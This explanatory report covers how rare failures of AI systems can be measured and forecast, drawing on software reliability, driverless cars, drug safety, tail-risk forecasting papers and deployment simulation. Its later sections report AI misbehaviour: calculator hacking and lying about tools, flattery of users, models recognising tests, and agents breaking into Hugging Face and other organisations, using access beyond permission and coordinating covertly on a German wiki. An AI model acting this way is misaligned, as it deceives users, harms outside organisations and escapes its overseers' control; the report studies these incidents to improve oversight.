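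### Evidence from an older version

Some evidence from earlier versions should still count after an update, since successive versions often have much in common, but it is hard to decide how much. Littlewood and Strigini separate two sources of error in forecasts based on earlier versions: the old record may be too small, or the new version may differ from the old ones in an important way that nobody has seen before. They found no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

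A supplier's good history gives only limited assurance about its next update. Suppose its last five updates all kept failures below the level the retailer can accept. Littlewood and Strigini use the standard result that, for someone who starts with no opinion about the chance of success, the probability of another success after n successes in n attempts is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five good updates this is 6/7, which leaves a one in seven chance that the sixth is unacceptable.

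Evidence from before an update carries over best when the failure depends on a part the update doesn't change. Suppose an agent has never paid for the same order twice. If that is largely because a separate payment program rejects repeated order numbers, a new model shouldn't make much difference. If it is only because the old model checked the order history first, we don't yet know whether the new model does the same.

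The retailer could also take a middle course and count each old use as a fraction of a new one. At 10%, the 320,000 old refunds count as 32,000, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from one in 107,000 to about one in 10,700. The fraction is a matter of judgement, so the retailer should choose it before seeing how the new version performs. Williams and colleagues found that ChatGPT's failure rates tended to vary more within one model's time in service than between models. This suggests that a change of model needn't make the old evidence worthless, but also that a record from six months ago should be discounted somewhat even if the model has the same name.

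Evidence of failures should carry over to a new version more readily than a clean record does. If the old agent paid wrong accounts, it is reasonable to assume that the new one does too until evidence shows otherwise. The old agent made this error in one of every 1,000 refunds, and the retailer notices 12.5% of failures, so it would take 24,000 refunds without a recorded error, or about a week, to show that the rate had fallen at all. That still wouldn't show that the fix was harmless. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a worse fault than the one it removed, and that the only way to gain confidence in the repair seems to be to run the software for a long time without a failure.

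### Why testing can't replace the wait

Aviation engineers encountered this arithmetic decades ago. A common requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce that to 114 years. By the rule of three, a tester who wanted 95% confidence that the failure rate was no higher than this would need to test for three times as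 long without a single failure.

Fixing faults as they appear doesn't remove the need for long testing. Littlewood and Strigini examined a military-style command and control system whose engineers repaired it after each failure. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, while the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. The faults that cause frequent failures appear first, so the engineers remove those and are left with faults that rarely cause failures. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

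Having several systems check each other can make failures much rarer, but how much rarer depends on whether they fail independently. If three separately written programs each fail once in a million inputs, and fail independently, two of them will fail on the same input only about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli object that this figure rests entirely on the assumption of independence, and that testing for independence at such low rates would take as long as testing the whole system. Knight and Leveson tested the assumption at higher failure rates, where an experiment is feasible. They ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence predicts. Shared failures happen because some inputs are hard for different programmers to handle correctly.

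A retailer that uses a second language model to check refunds should expect the same problem. If the agent and the checker each make a mistake on one refund in 1,000, both will get the same refund wrong one time in a million only if the checker is no worse than usual at the refunds that confuse the agent. But some refunds, such as those involving two customers with the same name, could easily confuse both.

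Computers are now fast enough to make long test runs feasible, as Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper. They say the weak points are now the test environment and whatever judges the answers. A developer could test the refund agent on three million simulated payments, but a grader would have to label all three million correctly, and the simulated customers would have to resemble real ones.

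Another option is to require less reliability from the software itself. Draft guidance for Britain's nuclear industry in the early 1990s did not let designers claim a failure probability below one in 10,000 per demand for safety-critical software, so those who needed greater reliability had to add separate protection. A hospital could similarly add a simple program that blocks any dose above a fixed limit. Suppose it wants dangerous doses to reach patients less than once in a million uses. It would meet that target if the agent ordered a dangerous dose less than once in 10,000 uses and the program missed fewer than one in 100 of those orders. Checking the first figure takes 30,000 uses without a dangerous order, or 150 days, compared with 41 years to check the one-in-a-million target directly. Checking the second takes 300 test orders without a miss. However, the test orders must resemble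 the agent's real mistakes, and a dose limit would not prevent the right dose from going to the wrong patient.

### The mileage calculation for driverless cars

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, applied the same formula to driverless cars. In 2013, American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Google's test fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by then. (Waymo, as the project became, has since driven far more by carrying paying passengers.)

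A clean record is the easiest case. The table shows what Kalra and Paddock calculated for harder questions, again with 100 cars.

| What the cars must show | Miles needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A death rate no higher than human drivers', with no deaths | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Their actual death rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| A death rate 20% lower than human drivers' | 11 billion | about 500 years |

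The second row requires about 96 deaths, because the precision of an estimated rate depends on the number of failures observed. The third row is based on an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. If the cars were only 5% safer than people, showing it would take 215 billion miles. A small improvement over human workers, which sellers of AI products often promise, is therefore much harder to demonstrate than a large one.

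Milder failures can be measured sooner. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, and 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match human drivers on injuries. But people don't report every injury, which makes the human benchmark less certain, and a low injury rate is evidence about deaths only if the two tend to rise and fall together. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't establish the cars' safety by test-driving alone. They recommend other kinds of testing, limited pilot schemes, and regulations designed to change as evidence arrives.

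### How long drug harms take to surface

Harms from medicines can take years to surface after release. Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed the 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. By early 2017, 71 of them (32%) had at least one safety event, defined as a withdrawal for safety reasons, a new boxed warning (the most prominent kind on a US drug label) or a public safety communication. Among those 71, the median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years. Only three drugs were withdrawn, so most of the regulator's responses were warnings.

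Part of the delay arises because too few people take a drug in trials to reveal rare harms. If a trial gives a drug to 3,000 people and none has liver failure, the true rate could still be one in 1,000, and a million patients might then take the drug. But the 4.2 years also include the time doctors took to notice and report a harm, and the time the FDA took to investigate and decide. More or less scrutiny could therefore change the figure even if the drugs stayed the same.

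In 2007, Congress gave the FDA stronger powers to monitor drugs and require further studies. Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions Before and After…*, looked at drugs for which the FDA took a safety action within five years of approval. The median time to the first action was 3.1 years for drugs approved before the new powers took effect and 1.8 years for those approved after. These medians leave out drugs with no action in five years, so they can't show on their own whether detection became faster. When the researchers included every drug and adjusted for differences between them, they found no statistically significant change.

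Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, examined 52 cancer drugs that the FDA had approved early, on limited evidence. The FDA later took safety actions on 12 of the 13 drugs whose required follow-up studies included safety analyses (92%), and on 24 of the other 39 (62%). Mooghali and colleagues suggest that actively looking for harm may uncover more of it. But the FDA may also have asked for safety analyses where it already expected trouble, and the comparison is too small to distinguish between the two explanations.

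The drug figures can't be applied directly to AI. A popular chatbot gains in minutes the exposure that a new drug might take years to accumulate, so failures that occur within a single conversation should appear much sooner, provided someone notices them. AI systems also face attackers who adapt their methods to defeat them, which drugs do not. Harms that develop slowly are harder to detect in AI, because a drug's composition stays the same for as long as it is on sale and evidence about it can build up for years, while an AI model may be replaced within months. GPT-5 was due to leave ChatGPT about six months after its launch, whereas the median first action on a drug came after 1.8 years, even at the faster pace that Doernberg and colleagues found.

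## Can rare failures be predicted before release?

A developer may withdraw a model before its rarest failures have had time to appear in use, so estimating their frequency before release would help. The simplest method, described in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), is to give the model the same prompts many times, measure the failure rate and multiply it by the expected use. But by the rule of three, showing that a failure occurs less than once in a million answers requires about three million answers without a failure.

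Researchers have tried to predict rare failures before release by extrapolating from the prompts that come closest to causing a failure, by sampling from a less safe copy of the model, and by replaying real conversations through the new model. Each method has produced useful forecasts, but each can be badly wrong when the test lacks something that matters in real use.

### Extrapolating from the worst test queries

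*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures how close a query comes to causing a failure by its elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that a model's answer to the query shows the behaviour in question. Suppose a customer's message leads the refund agent to pay without checking the account in one answer out of 1,000, so p = 0.001. A tester who tries the message once will probably see nothing wrong, but the message is ten times as likely to cause this failure as one with p = 0.0001.

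Much of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few queries with the highest p. To forecast how high p will go, Jones and colleagues convert it to a score, using natural logarithms:

score = −log(−log p)

A higher p gives a higher score. The formula is useful because the highest scores it produces tend to rise by about the same amount each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, gives some grounds for expecting this pattern, but the pattern doesn't hold for every distribution.

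The next step is to rank the scores. In a test of 1,000 queries, about one query in 1,000 reaches the highest score and about one in 100 reaches the tenth highest. Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to the ten highest:

log(share of queries above the score) = a × score + b

The slope, a, is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. For a deployment of n queries, they set the share to 1/n and solve for the score:

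score that one query in n reaches = −(log n + b) ÷ a

The table shows an invented test of 1,000 messages to the refund agent. To keep the arithmetic simple, the line passes exactly through the first and tenth highest scores.

| One message in | Score | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.22 | 0.0001 | Test |
| 1,000 | −1.93 | 0.001 | Test |
| 10,000 | −1.65 | 0.006 | Forecast |
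| 100,000 | −1.36 | 0.02 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | −1.07 | 0.05 | Forecast |

The worst message in the test makes the agent fail once in 1,000 tries, but among a million messages we should expect one that makes it fail about once in 18.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance, then used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasting too low is the more dangerous error, because it could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

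The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average (1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale). If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 or so on average. Most of those misses probably involved tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 0.02. The probabilities were tiny partly because the researchers usually measured the chance of one exact harmful sentence, which is quick to compute, instead of the chance of any harmful answer. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled at least 100 answers per query and searched them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly forecast whether the highest p would exceed 0.5.

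A deployment can be likely to produce a failure even when each query is very unlikely to cause one. If 10,000 queries each have a one in 10,000 chance of causing a failure, there is a 63% chance of at least one failure. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk by drawing thousands of probabilities from the fitted line and the test results.

### When a dangerous kind of query is missing

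The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the method can fail even when this is true, because a small sample may leave out a rare kind of query.

Suppose one message in 5,000 concerns a customer who shares a name with another customer, and the refund agent is much more likely to fail on these. A test of 1,000 messages has an 82% chance of containing none of them, while 100,000 real messages will contain about 20. If the test contains none, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary messages, and the line forecasts only how bad the worst ordinary message will be. A more sophisticated curve wouldn't help, because the test scores contain no information about shared names.

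Schwarzer and Niekum tested eleven open models on 85,601 WildChat prompts that the dataset marks as toxic. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word, and made forecasts from random samples of 44 prompts. For all eleven models, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the true maximum was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

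Those factors describe the worst deployment sizes, and 44 prompts is a very small test. A separate analysis of the smallest Qwen model used a similar measure. Its forecasts from 1,000 prompts were too low on average, but those from 5,000 or 25,000 were too high. A developer therefore can't correct the forecasts by multiplying them all by the same safety factor.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that its worst behaviour becomes easier to forecast. During extra training, software repeatedly splits a set of prompts into a small "test" set and a large "deployment" set. It uses the test set to forecast the highest risk scores in the deployment set, then adjusts the model to reduce the forecast error. However, the model may become more predictable by becoming worse. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, an early version of the training cut the squared forecast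 error from 2.9 to 0.33, but raised the highest probability of a leak from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The researchers' main method therefore blocks the parts of each adjustment that would raise a risk score.

With that protection, training reduced the squared error in the password game by a factor of about 60 and made leaks far less likely. In the first attempts with toxic prompts, the trained models answered ordinary questions mostly with asterisks. A gentler version of the training reduced the error by a factor of 3.2, and its models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally.

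This is promising, but the researchers trained only models of up to 8 billion parameters, small by current standards. The training prompts must also include the rare kind of query. If the retailer's supplier trained on a million real messages, about 200 would involve shared names, and later tests could be small. If it trained on prompts its own staff invented, and nobody thought of shared names, the forecast would still miss failures involving them.

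### Sampling from a less safe copy

Extrapolation requires p for each test query, and measuring a small p directly takes thousands of answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce that number with importance sampling, a standard method for studying rare events. They create a copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, sample from the copy, and correct for the difference between the copy and the original.

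To make the copy, they record the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples and calculate the average difference between the two. Adding this difference to the model's activity while it writes makes harmful answers more likely. They can vary the strength of the change, mix in some of the original model's behaviour, or switch back to the original after the first few words. They then use a subset of the queries to search for the combination that should give the most stable estimates.

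The correction gives each harmful answer a weight:

weight = original model's probability of the answer ÷ copy's probability of the answer

The original model's estimated failure rate is the sum of the harmful answers' weights divided by the total number of samples. In the invented example below, the model can answer a query in only three ways.

| Answer | Probability in original | Probability in copy | Weight | Expected number in 1,000 samples from copy | Sum of weights |
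|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.9998 | 0.5 | Not counted | 500 | 0 |
| Harmful answer A | 0.00015 | 0.3 | 0.0005 | 300 | 0.15 |
| Harmful answer B | 0.00005 | 0.2 | 0.00025 | 200 | 0.05 |

The weights add up to 0.2, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.0002, which is the original model's true failure rate. A tester who sampled 1,000 answers from the original model would have an 82% chance of seeing no harmful answers. Real answers can be hundreds of words long, but a language model assigns a probability to each piece of text it writes, so software can calculate the probability of a whole answer under both versions.

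The copy has to be unsafe in the same ways as the original. Suppose the original also gives harmful answer C once in 10,000 times, but the copy gives it only once in 100,000. There is a 99% chance that 1,000 samples from the copy won't include C, which would make the estimate too low. If C does appear, its weight of 10 adds 0.01 to the estimate, which is 100 times too much. The method is still correct on average over many tests, but a developer who runs it once can't rely on that average.

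Angell and colleagues tested this method on five open models and 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. Its estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples per request, but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. As few as 500 were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000, whereas 500 direct samples would contain no failure 95% of the time. The comparison with direct sampling is weakest for the rarest failures. At a rate of one in 10,000, even 10,000 direct samples should contain only one failure on average, and the comparison left out requests whose direct samples contained no failures.

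The results also show that checking one answer per request can miss harmful replies. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was judged harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but for 74% of them, at least one of 10,000 sampled answers was. Some of those may be grading mistakes, since a grader that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests even if every answer were safe. Small changes in wording mattered too. Phi-4's estimated chance of answering a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes was less than one in a million, but it was 19% for the most dangerous of 25 rewordings.

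A low failure rate for one wording is therefore weak evidence that the system will rarely fail when customers word the same request differently. Angell and colleagues estimated the risk of many rewordings and used 30% of them to forecast the highest risk among the rest. The forecast worked well, but they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every original request probably had versions in both groups. That makes the forecast easier than one for requests nobody has tested.

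The method requires access to the model's internal workings, so the supplier could use it, but the retailer couldn't use it on a model it rents through a programming interface. The experiments covered only single replies from models that do not reason before answering. An agent's failure may depend on a long series of actions, and Angell and colleagues have so far only sketched how to extend the method to conversations with several turns.

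### Replaying real conversations

Both of these methods require someone to supply suitable queries. Williams and colleagues take them from ChatGPT's real traffic. They cut off a past conversation after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. Because they choose the conversations at random, they can use the share of bad replies directly to forecast the failure rate. After release, the same graders label the new model's real replies, which shows how accurate the forecast was. OpenAI calls this method deployment simulation and has started using it in its safety reviews before release, alongside targeted tests and attempts to provoke failures.

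The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, the researchers preregistered three predictions: that the simulation would beat a forecast of no change from the previous model, that it would beat forecasts based on prompts chosen for their difficulty, and that no new kind of misbehaviour would exceed a certain rate.

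The simulation did not beat the no-change forecast overall (p = 0.66). It was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but some of its errors on the others were large. The table shows some of the best and worst results, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2's actual rate (the no-change forecast) | Simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
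| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating facts it had reason to think false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Assuming that rates won't change is hard to improve on when they change little, but it can never predict that a failure will become more common. A developer who relied on it would have missed the tripling in lies about tools, which the simulation forecast almost exactly. The simulation was more accurate than assuming no change for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

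The simulation forecast the direction of large changes more accurately than the difficult prompts did, but its advantage was smaller when small changes were included. Across three changes of model, the rate of some kind of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly forecast whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts in seven (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were ties, because those prompts had produced no extremist content from any of the models. A developer also can't know before release which rates will change most, and across all 27 cases, the simulation was right in 20 (74%) and the difficult prompts in 16 (59%).

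The strongest evidence for the method comes from forecasts made with the outcomes hidden or reconstructed for past releases. The only forecasts filed before a release, on 6 March 2026 for GPT-5.4, did not significantly beat either alternative. The researchers then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before looking at the outcomes. These did beat the difficult prompts, but the researchers later corrected an error that had made the difficult prompts look worse. The corrected p-value was 0.047, and they do not treat the result as confirmatory.

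### The calculator error

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. In an earlier OpenAI post on testing with production data, Williams, Raymond and Carroll (2025) trace this behaviour to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of web tools. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, where it made up most of the model's deceptive behaviour in deployment.

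For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The forecast was also wrong about the direction of change, so a developer who believed it would have thought the problem was almost gone when it had more than tripled since GPT-5.2.

Williams and colleagues looked for the cause by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. A replay that worked exactly like the real product should have produced the same failure rates. Users' questions were the same, so any differences had to come from the replay itself. These differences accounted for most of the largest errors, apparently including the one for calculator hacking. Without them, the largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the replay generated replies with different software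 from ChatGPT's, and say they have since fixed this. Forecasts for later releases should show whether the fix was enough.

Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that replaying conversations can reveal failures nobody has thought of. The researchers were not tracking it when GPT-5.1 came out, but when they later simulated that release, an automated search of the replies found it. This is only one example, and the failure was fairly common.

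Their third prediction was that no new kind of misbehaviour would appear in more than about 0.003% of GPT-5.4's real conversations, and they found none. To set this limit, the researchers assumed that a search of about 700,000 conversations after the release would catch anything that appeared at least ten times. They allowed for up to ten new kinds of misbehaviour and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them, or 0.5% for each. A failure that should appear 20 times on average has about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times, so the limit is 20 in 700,000, or 0.0029%.

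A failure just below that limit could still happen more than 2,800 times a day in a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. The search might also miss some failures that appeared ten times. Replaying more conversations before release would help, but Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. They suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, an approach similar to importance sampling.

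### Models that recognise a test

Larger samples can't correct a forecast if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose the refund agent pays the wrong account once in 1,000 real refunds but never when it detects a simulation. Three million simulated refunds without an error would then suggest a failure rate below one in a million, which is 1,000 times too low.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) warn in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended. Ivanov, discussing Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4.6, notes that the outside evaluator Apollo Research cited such awareness as a reason it couldn't properly assess the model's alignment.

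Replaying real conversations makes a model less likely to recognize that it is being tested, because the prompts come from people who wanted help. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 reasoned about how its work would be checked or scored in 62 to 76% of samples from alignment tests, but in 0.12% of real conversations. For this and two other measures of test awareness, the rates in replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

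A drop in how often models mention being tested is harder to interpret. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model's test results would be more trustworthy if it recognised fewer tests, but it may recognise just as many and mention them less often.

### Simulated customers and simulated tools

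An agent is harder to simulate than a chatbot because it can change the systems it works on. Testing an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent, but recreating those systems exactly may be impractical. Williams and colleagues tried having another model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code from the same date, records of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

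They then showed a version of GPT-5.4 pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But GPT-5.4 also wrote the simulated tool responses, so it may be bad at spotting its own mistakes.

*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes a case much closer to the refund agent. Nubank, a digital bank, uses AI agents to help customers in Brazil with their cards. It screens new versions with a simulator called Snowglobe, which generates both the customers' messages and the responses of the bank's systems. A hundred simulated conversations take less than ten minutes and expose no real customer to a bad version.

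The researchers compared simulated and real conversations for four versions of the agent that had already been in use. The simulation ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the middle two, and its failure scores correlated with the real ones at 0.74. With only four versions, a correlation at least that strong in either direction would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. Simulated customers also typically wrote 111 words per conversation, compared with 19 for real customers, so an agent that handles their long explanations well may still fail when a real customer types "where's my card".

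Nubank's best evidence comes from using simulations to choose and fix a model before a live trial. The team tested 29 configurations of open models in more than 16,000 simulated conversations and chose a Qwen model. In simulation, this model failed to look up the required information properly in 35.2% of conversations, compared with 2.4% for the model already in use. The team reduced these failures by changing the model's instructions before any customer used it. In the live trial, the share of customers who finished without asking for a human rose by 8.82 percentage points, with no significant change in satisfaction.

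The trial shows that simulation can help a company choose and improve an agent, but not that it can predict rare failures. The 16,000 conversations come to about 550 per configuration, so a configuration that showed no failures of a given kind could still fail that way about once in 180 conversations.

More simulated conversations would lower that limit, but only for failures that the simulation can reproduce. When Nubank's agent asks for a replacement card in a simulation, no request reaches the bank's systems. Instead, the simulator returns a plausible response in the right format, consistent with its earlier responses in the conversation. Alcobaça and colleagues say that this does not test side effects, delays, lasting changes to data or the behaviour of the underlying systems.

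The refund agent could fail in all of these ways. If the payment program is slow to respond, the agent might send the same payment again. Whether the customer then receives the money twice depends on the real payment program, so a simulated "payment successful" response can't show whether that would happen. Two simultaneous conversations about the same order could also lead to two refunds, but Snowglobe keeps each conversation separate, so neither can affect the other.

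At PocketOS, a simulation might have shown that the agent would delete a storage volume. But it would not have revealed that the volume held both the live database and its backups unless the simulation's builders already knew. To find such failures, a company needs to run the agent on a working copy of its systems filled with invented data. The copy must also be isolated, since PocketOS's agent was working in a separate test environment when it found a token that gave it access to the live systems.

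## Who discovers failures, and how much depends on who is looking?

Some failures will get past any test, and someone has to notice them after deployment. Users see a system's answers but not its logs. A company harmed by an agent can see the damage but may not know who caused it. The developer has the logs but may not be searching them, and outside researchers have only public traces. In the summer of 2026, the number of known failures rose steeply soon after people started looking for them, so the rise may not mean that failures became more common.

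### Users and the flattering chatbot

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks. Results on the standard tests, which covered areas such as maths, coding and chat, generally looked good, and the small number of users who were given the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers who tried the model by hand said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. But their testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy, and OpenAI had no separate test for it, so the company relied on the users' reactions and released the update.

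A larger trial would probably have been just as misleading, because the problem was what OpenAI measured: thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If 60 users in 100 prefer the flattering version and 40 prefer the old one, the update looks like an improvement, even if ten of the 40 found it alarming. OpenAI also suspects that the flattery came partly from a change that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. If so, OpenAI was checking the update with the same signal that had helped cause the flattery.

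OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, the company had concluded from user feedback and internal data that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts an exchange in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT replied with slogans celebrating hunger. On Wednesday, the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) noted that several journalists had already contacted him about the problem.

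Users could find this failure quickly because it changed ChatGPT's general tone, and daily users could compare the new version with the old. A tenant who gets one wrong answer about her deposit has nothing to compare it with. But we can't tell from the complaints how many people the flattery affected, because those who enjoyed it had no reason to complain. OpenAI has since said it will treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release and may let volunteers try some updates first. Volunteers might have caught the flattery where the ratings didn't reveal it, because they can explain what bothers them.

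### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit weaknesses in software, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were running inside OpenAI with fewer safeguards than its products have, so the case is little evidence of how ChatGPT behaves in ordinary use. It still counts as an incident, even though it began in a test, because it harmed Hugging Face.

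The table shows who noticed what, based on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

| Date | Who | What they noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI | Agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff | An alert about suspicious activity, which they traced to agents |
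| 16 July (date of disclosure) | Hugging Face | An intrusion by an AI agent of unknown origin |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security monitoring | Unusual activity involving internal credentials |
| 20 July | OpenAI's investigators | The link between their own agents and Hugging Face |

Hugging Face had caught and contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had the records that could have identified the attacker but had not connected them to the attack. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about whether the intrusion had affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI discovered that its own agents were the intruders.

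People at OpenAI had therefore seen signs of trouble about eight weeks before the company understood what was happening. The on-call staff who investigated the June alert decided the test could continue. On 5 July, the security team opened an investigation into the failure of an internal service. The people leading it did not realise that agents were passing messages to each other. Another team had seen this in May, but the information had not reached the investigators.

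OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. But alerts are much harder to interpret before anyone knows the outcome, and some suspicious activity was to be expected because the tests required agents to attack simulated systems. A better rule might have been to stop the test whenever an agent acted outside its permitted area, whether or not staff thought the action was dangerous.

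Hugging Face detected an intrusion that OpenAI had missed. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own tests, and it found that its models had hacked three real organisations without its knowledge. The earliest case was from April, according to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026). In one case, a model took several hundred rows of data from a company that shared a name with the test's fictional target. PBS reported that two of the three organisations said that, unlike Hugging Face, they had not detected the activity, and that Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

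Other searches soon turned up similar cases. Irregular, a security company that had worked with Anthropic on its review, told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI's models had also attacked a real website during one of its tests. The UK's AI Security Institute found its case faster, beginning an evaluation on 25 July, detecting unusual data transfers on 28 July and containing the activity within about an hour (OpenAI, 2026). The institute was monitoring traffic leaving the test, which revealed the problem without anyone having to judge what the agents were trying to do.

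### The German wiki

The best-known discovery by outside researchers involved DSEwiki, a site for German software developers. It had received about 20 edits in the previous decade when OpenAI's agents started posting there on 24 May 2026. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. They found roughly 17,000 posts under more than 3,700 names. The agents were working on timed research tasks and used the wiki to pass each other answers and links.

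A moderator of the wiki had noticed the posts in June and begun deleting them. The researchers worked out where the posts came from and made the case public. Some of the agents had chosen names such as "OpenAIResearcher", and nearly all the edits came from Microsoft's cloud service. Visitors from OpenAI's network appeared on 21 June, and the editing stopped the next day. Fortune (2026) reports that the researchers concluded OpenAI staff had probably found out and shut the agents down. The public did not learn about the incident until 4 September, nearly 11 weeks later.

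OpenAI said that it had treated the wiki posts as a research matter rather than a security incident. It had handled the Hugging Face episode as a security incident, and announced its involvement the day after making the connection. But it usually reported misalignment, meaning model behaviour that departs from what the developer intended, in research papers and in the safety reports that accompany new models, and it saw the wiki posts as another example of behaviour it had already described there.

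The distinction has some basis, since filling a wiki with notes is much less serious than breaking into a company. But OpenAI now concedes that the distinction is becoming harder to maintain. A general description in a safety report doesn't help a moderator who wants to know who is flooding the site and how to stop it. OpenAI's staff could have told the wiki's owners what was happening without first deciding whether the behaviour was scientifically new.

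Once the researchers published their findings, other people knew what to search for. *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known*, a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, describes six independent investigations that found agents' messages on more than ten other websites. Reuters noted that the activity was in some respects closer to spam than to hacking. In a follow-up to its article on the wiki, Fortune (2026) reported nearly 30 edits on a chemistry site built by a high-school teacher, and more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites where agents had coordinated their work on a question about cancer statistics in Iowa.

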